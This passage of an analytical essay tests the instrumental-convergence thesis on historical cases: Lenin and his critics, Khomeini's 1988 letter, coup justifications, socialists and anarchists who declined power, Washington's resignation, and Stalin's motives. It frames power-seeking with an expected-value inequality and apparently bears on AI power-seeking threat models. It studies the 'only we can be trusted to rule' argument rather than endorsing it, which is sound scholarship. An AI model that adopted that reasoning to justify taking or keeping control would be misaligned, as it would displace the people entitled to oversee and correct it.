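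Lenin replied the same year, in *The Proletarian Revolution and the Renegade Kautsky*. He had a good answer on timing, because he had publicly called a state of soviets superior to a parliamentary republic in April 1917, long before any vote. More broadly, he argued that "pure" democracy cannot exist while there are classes, so every state is democratic for one class and a dictatorship over another. He also pointed to different elections, those to the national congress of soviets, in which the Bolshevik share of delegates rose from 13 per cent in June 1917 to 51 per cent in October and 61 per cent in January 1918.

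Those figures show that support for the party was growing quickly among people who took part in soviets. They can't show what the whole country wanted, because the soviets excluded much of the middle class and gave townspeople more weight than peasants. The defence based on April 1917 is stronger, but even if Lenin already regarded the Assembly as an inferior institution, he still used it that September as a reason for putting his party in power.

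Rosa Luxemburg's criticism is harder to dismiss because she supported the October seizure of power. Luxemburg, a Polish-German revolutionary, wrote *The Russian Revolution* in a German prison in 1918. She argued that if the Assembly no longer reflected what people thought, the Bolsheviks should have called an election for a new one without delay, rather than use its defects as a reason to have no such body at all. She thought a socialist government would make mistakes, because nobody yet knew exactly how to build socialism, and would need free criticism to discover them. Without elections, a free press and open debate, she expected public life to die out, until a few dozen leaders ran everything and workers' representatives met to applaud them. She made allowances for war and isolation, but thought the real danger began when the Bolsheviks turned measures forced on them into a theory for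 others to copy.

Her argument concerns the value of q_us. Even if the Bolsheviks were the best party in 1917, they could have become worse by removing whatever could correct them. She did not hold to every part of this argument. After the German revolution of November 1918, she campaigned for workers' councils and against a national assembly.

Leon Trotsky, who had led the October rising alongside Lenin, bluntly answered Kautsky in *Terrorism and Communism* (1920). Critics had accused the Bolsheviks of replacing the dictatorship of the soviets with that of their own party. Trotsky replied that the dictatorship of the soviets had been possible only through the dictatorship of the party, and that this was not a substitution because the Communists expressed the fundamental interests of the working class. This is the indispensability belief in a form that no election could disprove, because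 if the party's will and the workers' interests are the same by definition, anyone who votes against the party must be mistaken.

Some party members later applied this reasoning to their own minds. *The Revolution Devours Its Children* (Halfin, 2009) quotes the senior official Iurii Piatakov, who said that if the party required it, he could expunge from his brain within twenty-four hours ideas he had cherished for years. A person who gives up his ideas in this way has no independent understanding of the goal by which to judge whether the party still serves it.

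### Khomeini's letter of 1988

In lectures in 1970, nearly a decade before he held any office, Khomeini argued that God had given laws for the whole of social life, that laws need someone to enforce them, and that experts in Islamic law should therefore govern. The lectures became the book *Governance of the Jurist*. The Shah's government banned it and imprisoned people for owning it.

After the 1979 revolution, Khomeini became Iran's supreme leader. The new constitution gave a Guardian Council, half of whose members were clerics, the power to reject legislation that broke Islamic law. In a speech from this period, reprinted in the Internet Modern History Sourcebook, Khomeini said that people who considered Islam incapable of running the country had "nothing at all to do with our people", and that it was a mistake to measure Islam by Western standards. He said the mosques had made the revolution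 and intellectuals should help to preserve them.

In late 1987 Khomeini ruled that Iran's government could impose conditions on employers who used its services. The secretary of the Guardian Council asked for clarification, since some people took this to mean that the state could override religious law on contracts. The president, Ali Khamenei, tried to calm such fears in a Friday sermon on 1 January 1988. Iran Data Portal's *Admonition to Ayatollah Khamenei on the Limits of the Valiye Faqih's Authority* includes the sermon's text. Khamenei said that because an employer relies on public electricity, roads and ports, the state may require him to treat his workers decently in return, but only "within the accepted framework of Islamic judgments and no further".

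Khomeini rejected that limit five days later, in a letter published by Iran Data Portal as *Letter to President Khamenei* (1988). He wrote that government is one of the primary laws of Islam and takes precedence over all the secondary ones, "even prayer and fasting and the hajj pilgrimage". He said the ruler may demolish a mosque that stands in the way of a road, or close mosques when necessary. The state may also cancel religiously valid contracts it has made with its own people, if they turn out to harm the country or Islam, and may temporarily stop the pilgrimage to Mecca.

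Khomeini listed the practices that would have to give way, including some of the central duties of the religion his government existed to uphold. Other movements have sacrificed much more for power, but few leaders have described the sacrifice so plainly. Robespierre called terror a product of virtue, and Lenin called the soviets a higher form of democracy, so each could present his actions as a better version of the ideal.

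Traditional religious law did not provide for conscription, customs duties, currency controls, compulsory purchase for roads or most measures against drugs. He argued that a government limited to the secondary laws could do none of these things. He also said the state could block a religious practice only while the practice harmed the interests of Islam. A devout person who cares only about prayer might well accept a month of closed mosques to save the state that keeps mosques open. Worship can therefore remain the goal even when protecting the state takes priority over a particular act of worship.

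That reading is harder to sustain for two reasons. First, the government decides what the interests of Islam are, and Khomeini mentioned nobody who could overrule it. Second, he no longer described government as merely a means. In 1970 he had argued that jurists must rule because divine law needed enforcing, but by 1988 he held that government itself was a divine law, a branch of the absolute authority God had given to the Prophet. For someone who believes that, keeping power is part of the final goal, and the neglect of prayer no longer counts as evidence that power has stopped serving its purpose.

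The dispute was brief. A report in the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988) called the letter a rare personal attack, and the speaker of parliament, Hashemi Rafsanjani, welcomed it. Within days, the Los Angeles Times reported, Khomeini was praising Khamenei as one of the "able limbs" of the republic. In February Khomeini set up a council that could overrule the Guardian Council in the interests of the state. Iranian pilgrims stayed away from Mecca from 1988 to 1990, at least as much because of a quarrel with Saudi Arabia as because of any doctrine. When Khomeini died in 1989, Khamenei succeeded him and inherited the powers he had tried to limit.

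### How common is the argument?

In these cases, three very different final goals led to similar claims on the state, as the convergence thesis would predict. The cases can't show how often this happens, because they are famous examples of the pattern. Anyone who looks for ideologues who seized power and kept it will find some, however strongly ideals and ambition are usually linked.

Yukawa, Kushima and Hidaka (2019), in *Coups, Justification, and Democracy*, collected the public justifications for all 106 successful military coups between 1975 and 2014, counting a coup as successful if its leaders held power for at least seven days. They searched press archives for broadcasts, news conferences and interviews in which the perpetrators gave their reasons, and sorted these into eight categories: democracy, the economy, bad governance, disorder at home, threats from abroad, ideology, the military's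 own grievances, and everything else. A coup could fall into several categories.

Coup leaders offered a public justification in 93.4 per cent of cases, all but seven. They rarely mentioned the military's own interests, although scholars consider disputes over those interests a very common cause of coups. In a typical case, in Bangladesh in 1982, General Hussain Muhammad Ershad overthrew a president who had decided to reduce the army's authority, but he publicly cited democracy and corruption as his reasons.

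The reasons coup leaders gave also changed over time. Appeals to ideology disappeared after the Cold War, while appeals to democracy became frequent and then declined in the later 2000s. Yukawa and colleagues attribute that rise and decline to foreign opinion. They argue that coup leaders spoke of democracy while other governments were punishing coups, and had less need to once the criticism eased. If that is right, many of them chose reasons to suit their audience, though some may have believed what they said. The researchers treat the stated reasons as claims rather than actual motives.

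Nearly everyone who takes power by force says it is for the public good, including greedy officers, so the claim is weak evidence of goal-driven ambition. The categories also leave out the most important step in the zealot's argument, which is that only his own faction is fit to rule. An officer who blames the government for corruption is making the much weaker claim that the people in office are unfit.

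Coup leaders' actions after taking power are more informative than their arguments for taking it. Field Marshal Suwar al-Dahab took power in Sudan in 1985, promised to hand it to civilians by April 1986, and held an election. Captain Valentine Strasser made a similar promise in Sierra Leone in 1992, but was still in office when fellow officers removed him in January 1996. Growing protests had pushed Sudan's ruling council towards the vote, so even that case doesn't clearly show a leader giving up power because his goal required it.

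The dataset has its own selection problem. It leaves out failed coups, whose leaders seldom get the chance to explain themselves, and covers only seizures of power by soldiers and other insiders, so it would not include a movement like the Bolsheviks.

War might also explain the three famous cases. France and Russia were fighting foreign and civil wars, and Iran was in the eighth year of its war with Iraq. Governments with no utopian programme also take emergency powers and delay elections in wartime. The British parliament repeatedly extended its own term during the Second World War, so Britain went ten years without a general election. But it held one in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered, and Winston Churchill lost and resigned. Danger can therefore explain why a government suspends the rules, but it explains much less about why the government keeps them suspended after the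 danger has passed.

The three cases also leave out people who shared the ideals but never tried to rule, and Russia in 1917 had many of them. Other socialist parties controlled the soviets for months before the Bolsheviks did and declined to govern through them.

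## Why did others with the same ideals decline power?

Most of Russia's organised socialists in 1917 shared Lenin's goal but not his ambition, which suggests that a goal alone is not enough to make people seek power. At the soviets' first national congress that June, the Socialist Revolutionaries had 285 delegates, the Mensheviks 248 and the Bolsheviks 105, according to *First All-Russian Congress of Soviets* (1917) in the newspaper Rech'. The two larger parties already had ministers in a coalition with liberals and wanted no more power than that.

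Irakli Tsereteli, a Menshevik minister, told the congress that no party in Russia was asking the government to resign and hand over power. Lenin called out that there was one. In the same speech, reprinted in Ascher's *The Mensheviks in the Russian Revolution* (1976), Tsereteli complained that politicians on the right and left each wanted the other side to govern and fail so that the country would turn to them. Declining power can therefore be a tactic for getting it later.

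### Socialists who would not govern alone

The Mensheviks believed that Russia needed two revolutions, one to bring democracy and modern capitalism, and another to bring socialism after industry had created a large working class with political experience. A socialist party that took office too early would have to push the revolution forward while protecting capitalism from the party's own supporters. In 1905 a Menshevik conference therefore resolved that the party should neither seize power nor share it in a provisional government. The classic warning came from Friedrich Engels, who wrote in *The Peasant War in Germany* that the worst thing that can happen to the leader of an extreme party is having to govern before the movement is ripe. The Menshevik Wladimir Woytinsky recalled in *Rise and Fall of Democracy in Russia*, part of his memoirs, that Tsereteli reminded Lenin of this warning in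 April 1917.

The 1905 Menshevik conference said the party should "endeavour to seize power and hold on to it as long as possible" only if revolution spread to the advanced countries of western Europe. Such a revolution would have made the Mensheviks want power, as Lenin did, without changing their goal. By the autumn of 1917 Lenin was predicting revolution in Germany, so he and the Mensheviks disagreed partly about what German workers would do.

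This is unusually good evidence that the Mensheviks declined power because of their beliefs, since they had set out their condition for taking it in a resolution twelve years before they faced the choice. They did not follow the whole resolution, though, because it also ruled out the junior place in the cabinet that they accepted in May 1917.

On 3 and 4 July, by the Russian calendar, just after the liberal Kadet ministers had resigned, tens of thousands of armed workers, soldiers and sailors marched on the palace where the soviets' executive committee was meeting. They demanded that the committee take sole power. One worker supposedly shook his fist at Viktor Chernov, the Socialist Revolutionaries' leading thinker, and shouted, "Take the power, you son-of-a-bitch, when they give it to you." Trotsky, who helped rescue Chernov from the crowd, admits in *The History of the Russian Revolution*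 that this may be only an anecdote.

Nikolai Sukhanov, a socialist journalist who was in the hall, describes in *Sukhanov on the July Days* (1955) how a worker with a rifle leapt onto the platform and accused the committee of betraying his class. The Menshevik chairman, Nikolai Chkheidze, leaned down and handed him a leaflet telling demonstrators to go home. The committee was willing to use soldiers to stop the crowd from giving it power. According to Trotsky, it had been telephoning for loyal troops, and its majority sang the Marseillaise when they arrived before dawn.

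In a public statement that month, the Mensheviks argued that only a minority of Russians supported the soviets and that seizing power would produce no bread. They also thought the Kadets had walked out to leave the socialists alone with the chaos. Most members of the executive committee feared that taking power without confirmed support in the provinces would start a civil war, according to 1914-1918-online's *July Crisis 1917 (Russian Empire)* (2014).

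Woytinsky gives more practical reasons elsewhere in his memoir, *Stormy Passage*. He expected Lenin to attack again, and he doubted that the two moderate parties would support the measures needed to stop him, because some of their members still saw the Bolsheviks as misinformed comrades. He wrote this long afterwards, knowing that Lenin had attacked again. He also concedes, in *Rise and Fall of Democracy in Russia*, that the executive committees of the soviets and the peasants' congress could speak for the Russian masses better than any other body, including what remained of the cabinet. This is in tension with the party's public claim about a minority.

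Ascher thinks the moderates could probably have governed reasonably well, since the executive committee was already restoring order and the garrison was pledging its loyalty. If he is right, the moderates overestimated the danger of failure. But their decision to decline power depended even more on what they expected each government to achieve.

| | Their own side in power | Leaving the coalition in place | Main danger |
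|---|---|---|---|
| Lenin | Could bring peace and land | Hopeless | Missing the moment |
| Menshevik majority | Too early for socialism | Could last until the Constituent Assembly | Civil war |
| Iulii Martov, in July | Workable with all the soviet parties | Hopeless without the Kadets | A split among socialists |

For the majority, q_us was lower than q_other, so caring more about socialism would only have strengthened the case for waiting.

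Martov, who led the Menshevik left, shows how quickly one changed belief could reverse the decision to decline power. During the July demonstrations he proposed that the soviets should supply at least a majority of ministers. He argued that the last organised group of the Russian bourgeoisie had left the revolution, so nobody remained for the socialists to support. Like Lenin, he thought an active minority could lead while most people were passive.

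Martov had come round to Lenin's view that the soviets should govern, but he still had an inhibition that Lenin lacked, and he wanted several parties to govern together. After the Bolsheviks seized power in October, he persuaded his party to negotiate for a government of all the socialist parties. The party's only absolute condition was apparently an end to political terror, and the Bolsheviks refused.

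The theory of stages explains less well why the Socialist Revolutionaries declined power. Chernov thought that Russian farming could develop towards socialism without passing fully through capitalism, and his party counted working peasants and factory workers as one class of toilers. Badcock (2016), in *Personal and Political Networks in 1917*, describes the party's programme as a "third way" meant to avoid outright class war. A party with that aim had a strong reason to keep liberals in the government, whatever it thought about Russia's readiness for socialism.

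Many members of the Socialist Revolutionary Party disagreed with their leaders. In *Внутрипартийная борьба в партии эсеров по вопросу о вхождении ее представителей*, a study of the party's dispute over joining the cabinet, Mestkovsky (2024) shows that a group of worker members in Petrograd called for a government of workers and soldiers as early as March. Vladimir Zenzinov, a friend of the future prime minister Alexander Kerensky, got the soviet's executive committee to withhold their leaflet. His allies then set up a rival city committee, which acted as the party's highest body until its next congress. In April, a conference of delegates from the city's districts declared a coalition with the liberals unacceptable, but the leaders joined one in May.

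Mestkovsky is arguing against historians who present the party as the democratic alternative to Bolshevism, and the quarrels he describes in most detail took place in Petrograd. Still, they show that people who declined to rule Russia alone could fight hard to control their own party, so declining to take over the state is poor evidence that someone doesn't want power.

A more hostile explanation is that the moderates had other loyalties. Trotsky thought they were chained to the propertied classes. The Marxist historian Mike Haynes argues that they abandoned many of their own supporters in a fruitless attempt to reach Russia's ruling class. Zenzinov and his closest friends came from very rich families, but Badcock points out that many radicals to their left had similar lives, so wealth alone can't explain the choice.

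The moderates may also have simply failed to revise their beliefs as circumstances changed. Haynes cites the historian Ziva Galili's view that Menshevik ideas offered workable alternatives until July and "mounting hopelessness" afterwards. In September both parties backed a coalition without the Kadets, then ended up in one that included them. By then, they seemed to hold the belief that had justified their restraint more out of habit than conviction.

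Declining power doesn't prove that the moderates never really wanted socialism. If we treat willingness to seize power as the proof of real devotion, we make it impossible to test the claim that goals alone produce ambition. The Mensheviks' ideal was not identical to Lenin's, however, since they thought socialism had to come through majority rule.

### An ideal that forbids ruling

The anarchists of Catalonia had a goal that seemed to rule out governing. The CNT, a federation of unions, and the FAI, a closely linked anarchist organisation, wanted libertarian communism, in which unions and local communities would run the economy without a state. Wetzel's *Workers Power and the Spanish Revolution* quotes Joan Ferrer, who led the CNT's commercial workers in Barcelona, as saying that "everything should start from the worker".

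In July 1936 Spanish generals rose against the Republic. In Barcelona, members of the anarchist CNT and loyal police defeated them within two days, and workers seized thirty thousand rifles from a barracks, according to Guillamon's *Barricades in Barcelona*. On 20 July the president of Catalonia, Lluís Companys, received the anarchist leaders. One of them, Juan García Oliver, later recalled that Companys told them they were masters of the city and offered to step down or serve beside them. Companys also proposed a committee on which they would sit with the other anti-fascist parties.

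At a regional meeting, the CNT debated whether to take power. García Oliver recalled in his memoirs that he urged the CNT to "go for everything", which meant proclaiming libertarian communism and running Catalonia itself. Federica Montseny objected that this would require an anarchist dictatorship. Diego Abad de Santillán warned of foreign intervention. Only one district's delegates supported García Oliver, and the CNT joined the new Central Committee of Antifascist Militias.

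His memoirs came out in 1978, and he had not always told the story that way. In 1937 he publicly defended choosing collaboration over dictatorship. He had already moved from opposing the militias committee to championing it in the summer of 1936, according to *Building Utopia* by the anarchist writer Stuart Christie. That summer he also told the militia leader Buenaventura Durruti that the revolution had to give way to the needs of the war. It is hard to know how serious he was about his proposal when he made it.

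Montseny's objection was stronger than an ordinary scruple, which a valuable enough goal can outweigh. If libertarian communism means that nobody rules, an anarchist dictatorship would already have failed to achieve it. In that case q_us is close to zero, and no increase in V helps the case for seizing power. An anarchist could avoid this conclusion only by promising that the dictatorship would be temporary, and anarchists had spent decades refusing to believe that promise from Marxists.

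The CNT-FAI's leaders also had practical reasons to decline power. Christie writes that its committee leaders expected a long war and wanted to postpone libertarian communism until they had won it. Many ordinary members thought the revolution and the war were inseparable, and they took over factories and land at once. The American anarchist Sam Dolgoff thinks fear of a fascist victory, which would have destroyed the movement, accounts for only part of García Oliver's position. Since principle and calculation both favoured declining power, the July meeting can't show which was decisive.

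The CNT's conduct that autumn suggests that the principle was weaker than it looked. It entered the Catalan government in September and the Republic's cabinet in November, where García Oliver became minister of justice and Montseny minister of health. Peirats's *The CNT in the Spanish Revolution* gives each episode a chapter. The central government controlled the gold reserves and the purchase of arms abroad, and Franco's army was at the edge of Madrid. Anarchists who stayed outside the government would have depended on ministers who distrusted them.

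This gives instrumental convergence some support. A movement whose ideal forbade ruling still came to want office, because it needed weapons and had to survive. But it asked only for a share of power, and it left the cabinet after fighting broke out in Barcelona in May 1937 between anarchists and their nominal allies.

Other anarchists judged both decisions harshly. Militiamen who had refused to become regular soldiers formed the Friends of Durruti in early 1937. Their pamphlet *Towards a Fresh Revolution* argued that the CNT should have replaced the government with a revolutionary junta. Guillamon calls the outcome of July an armed victory followed by "political capitulation". Defenders of collaboration reply that anarchists in power would have had to fight Franco, the Republic and perhaps foreign navies at once, while ruling many Catalans who were not anarchists.

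The choice may have been less stark than either side supposed. That September the CNT itself proposed a government based on the two big union federations, but the socialist prime minister rejected the idea. The critics have a strong case that collaboration failed, since the anarchists lost their independence and then the war, but a much weaker one that ruling alone would have succeeded. Few anarchists would have called it a victory if success had come through a lasting dictatorship.

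### A limit on one's own power

George Washington's resignation as commander of the American army is a simpler case, because his cause included civilian control of soldiers. On 23 December 1783, with independence secured, he appeared before Congress to give back "the trust committed to me". He began his *Resignation Address* by noting that the events on which his resignation depended had taken place. In its reply, published by the American Revolution Institute as *United States Congress to George Washington* (2021), Congress praised him for always respecting "the rights of the civil power".

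When George Washington resigned his command, he behaved as an agent would if it valued command only as a means. His task had a definite end, and keeping command would have damaged part of what he had fought for. Many people believed he could have become a king or dictator, according to the archivists' introduction to *Letter from George Washington to Congress Inquiring About the Preferred Form*, the letter in which he asked Congress how it would like him to resign. Nobody can be sure they were right, since most of his army had already gone home.

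Washington's motives for resigning his commission may have been mixed. Resigning won him great admiration and helped make him the obvious choice for president, as Hillman explains in *Resignation of Military Commission*. A man who wanted fame more than command could have done the same. But he also left the presidency after two terms, which is at least consistent with his having resigned on principle.

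### Changing the world without taking power

The Zapatistas, a mostly Maya movement in southern Mexico, eventually made refusing state power part of their programme. When they seized several towns in Chiapas on 1 January 1994, they issued a declaration ordering their forces to advance on the capital and let the people they liberated elect their own authorities. A ceasefire followed within two weeks. In 1996 they called for a civilian organisation whose members would neither hold nor seek elected office. They concentrated on running their own villages, with schools, clinics and councils whose members took turns.

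John Holloway, an Irish-born political theorist who teaches in Mexico, turned this approach into a general argument in *Change the World Without Taking Power* (2002). He separates "power-to", people's capacity to do things together, from "power-over", some people's command over what others do. He thinks the state depends too closely on capitalist society to be a neutral tool, so whoever captures it must keep that society working. A movement organised to win the state also has to rank and discipline its members and put aside whatever doesn't help it win, so by the time it takes office it has learned to practise the power-over it set out to abolish.

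Holloway's distinction is close to the one between power in the broad sense and power in politics. He doesn't dispute that most goals require the ability to do things, but he denies that command over others is a useful means to a society where no one has such command. This extends Montseny's objection from anarchists to everyone who wants people to be free.

Marxist critics such as Alex Callinicos and Daniel Bensaïd replied that a movement that ignores the government will still have to deal with its police and army. They can point to the Zapatistas' history. A 1995 law suspended arrest warrants against Zapatista leaders while talks continued, so the leaders' liberty depended partly on politicians in Mexico City. The government signed an agreement on indigenous rights in 1996, but in 2001 Congress, where the Zapatistas had no votes, passed a much weaker version.

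Holloway can answer that movements that captured the state have mostly failed to create free societies either. That is a fair reply about the final goal, but it doesn't help a village that needs protection this year. Still, the Zapatistas kept their communities going for decades, so the critics overstate if they mean that movements that decline state power always lose.

The Zapatistas' refusal is weak evidence about their ambition, though, because a few thousand poorly armed fighters had almost no chance of taking Mexico and gave up little by not trying. The Russian moderates and the Catalan anarchists declined power that they could plausibly have had. The Zapatistas did govern their own territory, where they were able to, and they tried to limit the danger by rotating offices and making officials answer to assemblies.

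### Who gets remembered

The inequality predicts these refusals, because a goal gives people a reason to seek power only if they hold certain beliefs about what they and others would do with it. This explanation can be applied too easily, because an inventive historian can find a belief to fit any decision. The Mensheviks' resolution of 1905 and Washington's stated conditions are more convincing than reasons people gave under pressure or in exile. Some refusals came from an inhibition or from the content of the ideal, so correcting a mistaken forecast would not have changed them.

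It is much harder to say how common refusal is, because movements that refuse power are more easily lost from the record. The Bolsheviks closed the Mensheviks' main newspaper within weeks of taking power and expelled the party from the soviets in 1918. In 1920 the Menshevik leader Fyodor Dan wrote that growing numbers of his colleagues were joining the Communists. He thought most were not careerists but had a "craving for activity" that a powerless party couldn't satisfy. A movement that declines power can therefore lose even the people who agreed with its refusal.

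Historians have less reason to study a party that declined power. The publisher of Ascher's 1976 book called it the first general history of Menshevism in any language. Badcock found only one book entirely about the Socialist Revolutionaries in 1917, although they were Russia's largest party that year. She links this neglect to their failure.

If historians write more often about movements that sought power, their readers will overestimate how common that is. Suppose that 20 of 100 movements with the same ideal try to rule, and that historians write about 10 of those 20 but only 4 of the other 80. Of the 14 movements readers learn about, 71 per cent sought power, though the true figure is 20 per cent. Famous refusals also distort the picture, since people remember Washington's partly because it was unexpected.

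A better sample would list the idealists before anyone knew who would win. The congress of June 1917 provides a small one. Of the 638 delegates from the three main socialist parties, 533, or about five in six, belonged to parties whose leaders declined sole power the next month. Those delegates did not each make the decision separately, and some would have chosen differently. Still, anyone studying Russian socialism that June would have had little reason to think that the ideal made its followers want to rule alone.

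## Did these leaders want power for themselves?

The Russian socialists who declined power in 1917 shared much of Lenin's ideal, so those who took power may have had a further motive, most obviously ego. Nobody can prove that a ruler lacked such a motive, because its absence leaves no documents, but some leaders left much better evidence than others. Joseph Stalin, who led the Soviet Union from the late 1920s until he died in 1953, is the main case because many of his private papers survive and historians still disagree about what drove him.

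### Stalin's private letters

Historians once commonly assumed that Stalin had little interest in ideas. Priestland explains in *Stalin as Bolshevik romantic* that some saw him as a practical builder of a modern state whose Marxism was only "skin-deep". If they were right, we would expect Stalin to have dropped the Marxism when he wrote to people he trusted.

There is strong evidence that Stalin believed in Marxism rather than using it as a pretext. His biographer Stephen Kotkin said in *Tracking Stalin's Rise to Murderous Tyrant* (Noden, 2016) that declassified documents show Communists, including Stalin, speaking the same way in private as in public. Davies and Harris report in *Joseph Stalin* that he used Marxist concepts even in his most intimate letters to his lieutenants Vyacheslav Molotov and Lazar Kaganovich. They also cite the historian Erik van Ree, who found that Stalin's non-fiction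 library was overwhelmingly Marxist and that he was still annotating it at the end of his life.

Priestland's account, which Davies and Harris summarise, distinguishes a deterministic side of Marxism, concerned with economic forces, from a romantic side that stresses will and heroism. Stalin moved between them but was most consistently drawn to the romantic side. That may matter for ambition, because someone who thinks willpower can transform a country can sincerely believe he is indispensable, and has much more reason to than someone who thinks economic forces decide everything regardless of who leads.

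Sheila Fitzpatrick, another historian of the Soviet Union, doubts that anyone can tell from these papers what Stalin really thought. In *Just like that*, a review of Kotkin's second volume, Fitzpatrick (2018) points out that Stalin's public statements were often deliberately misleading, and calls his personal archive "so beautifully crafted as to be a work of art".

Her warning applies to some documents more than others. Molotov kept the letters Stalin sent him and gave them to the party archive in 1969, so Stalin had no chance to remove any of them. But Stalin was still writing to a subordinate whose obedience he needed. Senior Bolsheviks also discussed nearly everything in Marxist terms, so using those terms in a letter about grain took no special devotion.

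### The man in the newspapers

The political scientist Robert Tucker began with what the Soviet press printed about Stalin. In 1951 he was working at the American embassy in Moscow and had been reading the psychoanalyst Karen Horney. In her theory, which Tucker (1982) describes in *Memoir of a Stalin Biographer*, an anxious child may imagine an ideal version of himself and gradually come to believe that this is who he is. He then has to keep proving it, which Horney called the search for glory. Since no one can live up to the image, he needs other people to confirm it, and he projects his self-hatred onto those who won't.

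Tucker wondered whether the genius the newspapers praised every day was Stalin's ideal version of himself. Tucker's colleagues thought Stalin merely tolerated the praise because it was useful propaganda for a people accustomed to tsars.

Tucker made a prediction, which is unusual in this kind of argument. He reasoned that if policy served Stalin's psychological needs, it should change soon after Stalin died, even in small matters. Stalin's government had refused exit visas to the Russian wives of foreigners, including Tucker's, which somewhat harmed its relations with other countries. Tucker thought Stalin saw any wish to leave as an insult to the country he ruled, and told his wife she would probably get her visa once Stalin was dead. Stalin died in March 1953. Within weeks the government abandoned a planned show trial of Jewish doctors, and by the end of June the Tuckers had left.

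The prediction came true, but that doesn't tell us whether Stalin was driven by ego or ideology. A ruler who distrusted foreigners out of Marxist conviction could have imposed the same policies, and they could have ended just as quickly once he was gone. Tucker showed that Stalin's personality mattered a great deal, but this doesn't establish that he craved glory.

He found more direct support in Nikita Khrushchev's secret speech of 1956. According to Khrushchev, Stalin edited his own official biography and marked the places where he thought the praise was insufficient. Khrushchev said Stalin also added the claim that he had never shown "the slightest hint of vanity, conceit, or self-adulation".

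Khrushchev had served Stalin for years and had an interest in blaming the terror on one man's character. Kotkin refuses to use such retrospective sources because people who know how a story ends will find early signs of the ending. There is also evidence that Stalin saw his personality cult as a tool. David Brandenberger, whose research Davies and Harris discuss, found that Stalin cut passages about his own life from the party's official history, which was meant for educated readers. Stalin allowed a separate biography for ordinary people because he thought they couldn't start with theory.

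Some evidence from the time does favour Tucker. *Stalin's Revolutionary Career Before 1917* (Tucker, 1971) describes a speech that Stalin gave to military cadets a week after Lenin's death in January 1924. Stalin told them that Lenin had written to him in Siberian exile in 1903, and that he regretted burning the letter. But Stalin had spent only a month at his place of exile, too short a time to write abroad and get a reply. The story dated his acquaintance with Lenin to the year Bolshevism began. It was also useful to him because he hoped to succeed Lenin, so someone who wanted power purely as a means might have told the same lie.

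Moshe Lewin, a historian of Soviet society, traced Stalin's ambition to the civil war of 1918 to 1920. Stalin came to see himself as a great strategist, while Trotsky, who had built the Red Army, got the credit. Lewin thought Stalin later destroyed the old Bolsheviks partly because they remembered how secondary his role had been. This helps explain why he killed men who had already surrendered to him politically. It can't explain most of the terror, whose victims also included Poles, Germans, horse thieves and runaway peasants, few of whom knew what Stalin had done in the civil war.

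### Wanting to be the one who does it

Tucker believed that Stalin sincerely saw himself as righteous and as a good ruler. In his 1973 biography, as quoted in The New York Review of Books, he wrote that Stalin's self-esteem was "bound up with his veneration of Lenin". So Tucker and Kotkin agree that Stalin was sincere, but sincerity doesn't exclude an ego motive, because a man can want socialism and also want to be the person who brings it about.

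The earlier inequality can show the difference this makes. Let G be the extra value that a leader places on the ideal if he is the one who secures it. The left side becomes

p[q_us(V + G) − q_other V].

Suppose his rivals are just as good as he is, so q_us and q_other are both 0.6, with p at 0.5 and V at 100. Without G, he should leave the work to them, as before. If G is 80, the left side is 0.5 × (108 − 60) = 24, which is more than the 20 on the right, so he tries to seize power.

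Unlike the enjoyment of office, G comes to a leader only if the ideal succeeds. A leader who wanted G would therefore study Marx at night, give up comforts for the cause and write the same things to his friends as to the public. He would differ from a selfless believer only in how he felt about somebody else achieving the ideal.

Collectivisation, the forced merging of peasant farms, is Kotkin's best evidence that Stalin acted from conviction. In *Stephen Kotkin on Stalin, Power, and the Art of Biography*, a Conversations with Tyler interview recorded in 2024, he says that voluntary collectives held about 1 per cent of arable land in 1928. Forcing the other peasants into collectives caused a famine and endangered the party's rule, but Stalin pressed on. A man who cared only about staying in office is unlikely to have taken that risk.

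A man who wanted glory might have collectivised agriculture. In his second volume, as the Los Angeles Times (1990) summarised it, Tucker argues that Stalin was following a "hero script" in which he would equal Lenin by leading a second October revolution. Collectivisation was part of that script. The policy is therefore good evidence that Stalin wanted more than office, but it doesn't show whether he was the believer Kotkin describes or the would-be hero Tucker describes.

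Kotkin's own account also includes wounded pride as a motive. He says Stalin remembered which party members had criticised him over collectivisation and later took revenge on them. Fitzpatrick finds the link between this criticism and the terror plausible but impossible to prove. She also reports Kotkin's view that no crisis forced Stalin to act in 1937, and that he could have sacked any official without killing him. Ideology alone explains those killings poorly, unless Stalin really believed in the conspiracies his police invented.

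The best evidence that Stalin did not cling to power is that he offered to resign as general secretary six times in the 1920s. Three of the offers survive in writing, and several witnesses reported the others. According to Kotkin, his colleagues refused each time because nobody else could run the regime or was as dedicated to the cause.

These offers to resign are consistent with Stalin wanting power only as a means. But they are weak evidence of that if he expected people to refuse, and each refusal strengthened his position. In October 1952 he again asked to give up his party post. The writer Konstantin Simonov remembered that Georgy Malenkov, who was chairing the meeting, looked terrified that somebody might agree. The offers of the 1920s are better evidence, since his colleagues could then have accepted. Kotkin thinks that ruling changed Stalin, so his motives in 1937 may have differed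 from those in 1924.

### Ambition as a crime

In revolutionary France, politicians could hardly admit to ambition. The historian Marisa Linton, in *Choosing Terror* (2013), describes how the Jacobins had to present themselves as men of virtue who wanted nothing for themselves. Under the monarchy, people had openly sought office and favours for their families, and the revolutionaries associated this with the corruption of the court. An ambitious deputy therefore had to deny his ambition in much the same words as a deputy who had none.

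It was easy to accuse a leader of wanting power for himself and almost impossible to refute the charge, because nobody could see another person's motives. In the autumn of 1792, an opponent accused Robespierre of seeking a dictatorship. Robespierre later denounced former friends as false patriots, and before his own fall deputies shouted him down as a tyrant. On Linton's account, the Jacobins' public modesty is almost no evidence of their motives, because they would have displayed it whatever they felt.

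These leaders' behavior when modesty meant giving up power is more useful evidence. In May 1791 Robespierre persuaded the first revolutionary assembly to bar its members from sitting in the next one. He lost his seat and stayed out of the national parliament for a year. But the rule also removed rivals who had more influence in the assembly than he did, and he kept his audience at the Jacobin Club.

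Saint-Just wrote more openly about his ambition. In a letter of July 1792, when he was 24 and stuck in the provinces, he said he felt able to make his mark on the century. He likened himself to Brutus, who killed Caesar to save the Roman republic, and lamented that Brutus should languish forgotten, far from Rome. Two months later he won a seat in the Convention. He plainly wanted greatness, but he wanted to be great for defending a republic, as Brutus had, so his wish to be admired was almost the same as his wish to serve liberty.

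### Does living simply prove anything?

Many revolutionaries lived plainly, which seems to suggest that they wanted little for themselves. The historian Bruce Mazlish described the type in *The Revolutionary Ascetic* (1976), with Robespierre, Lenin and Mao Zedong among his examples. Drawing on Freud and Weber, he argued that such leaders withdraw their love from particular people and attach it to an abstraction, such as the revolution. Self-denial is then politically useful, because a leader with few personal ties can give orders that pity or friendship would otherwise prevent. In Carlsmith's terms, such a leader has less inhibition and probably less satisfaction with private life.

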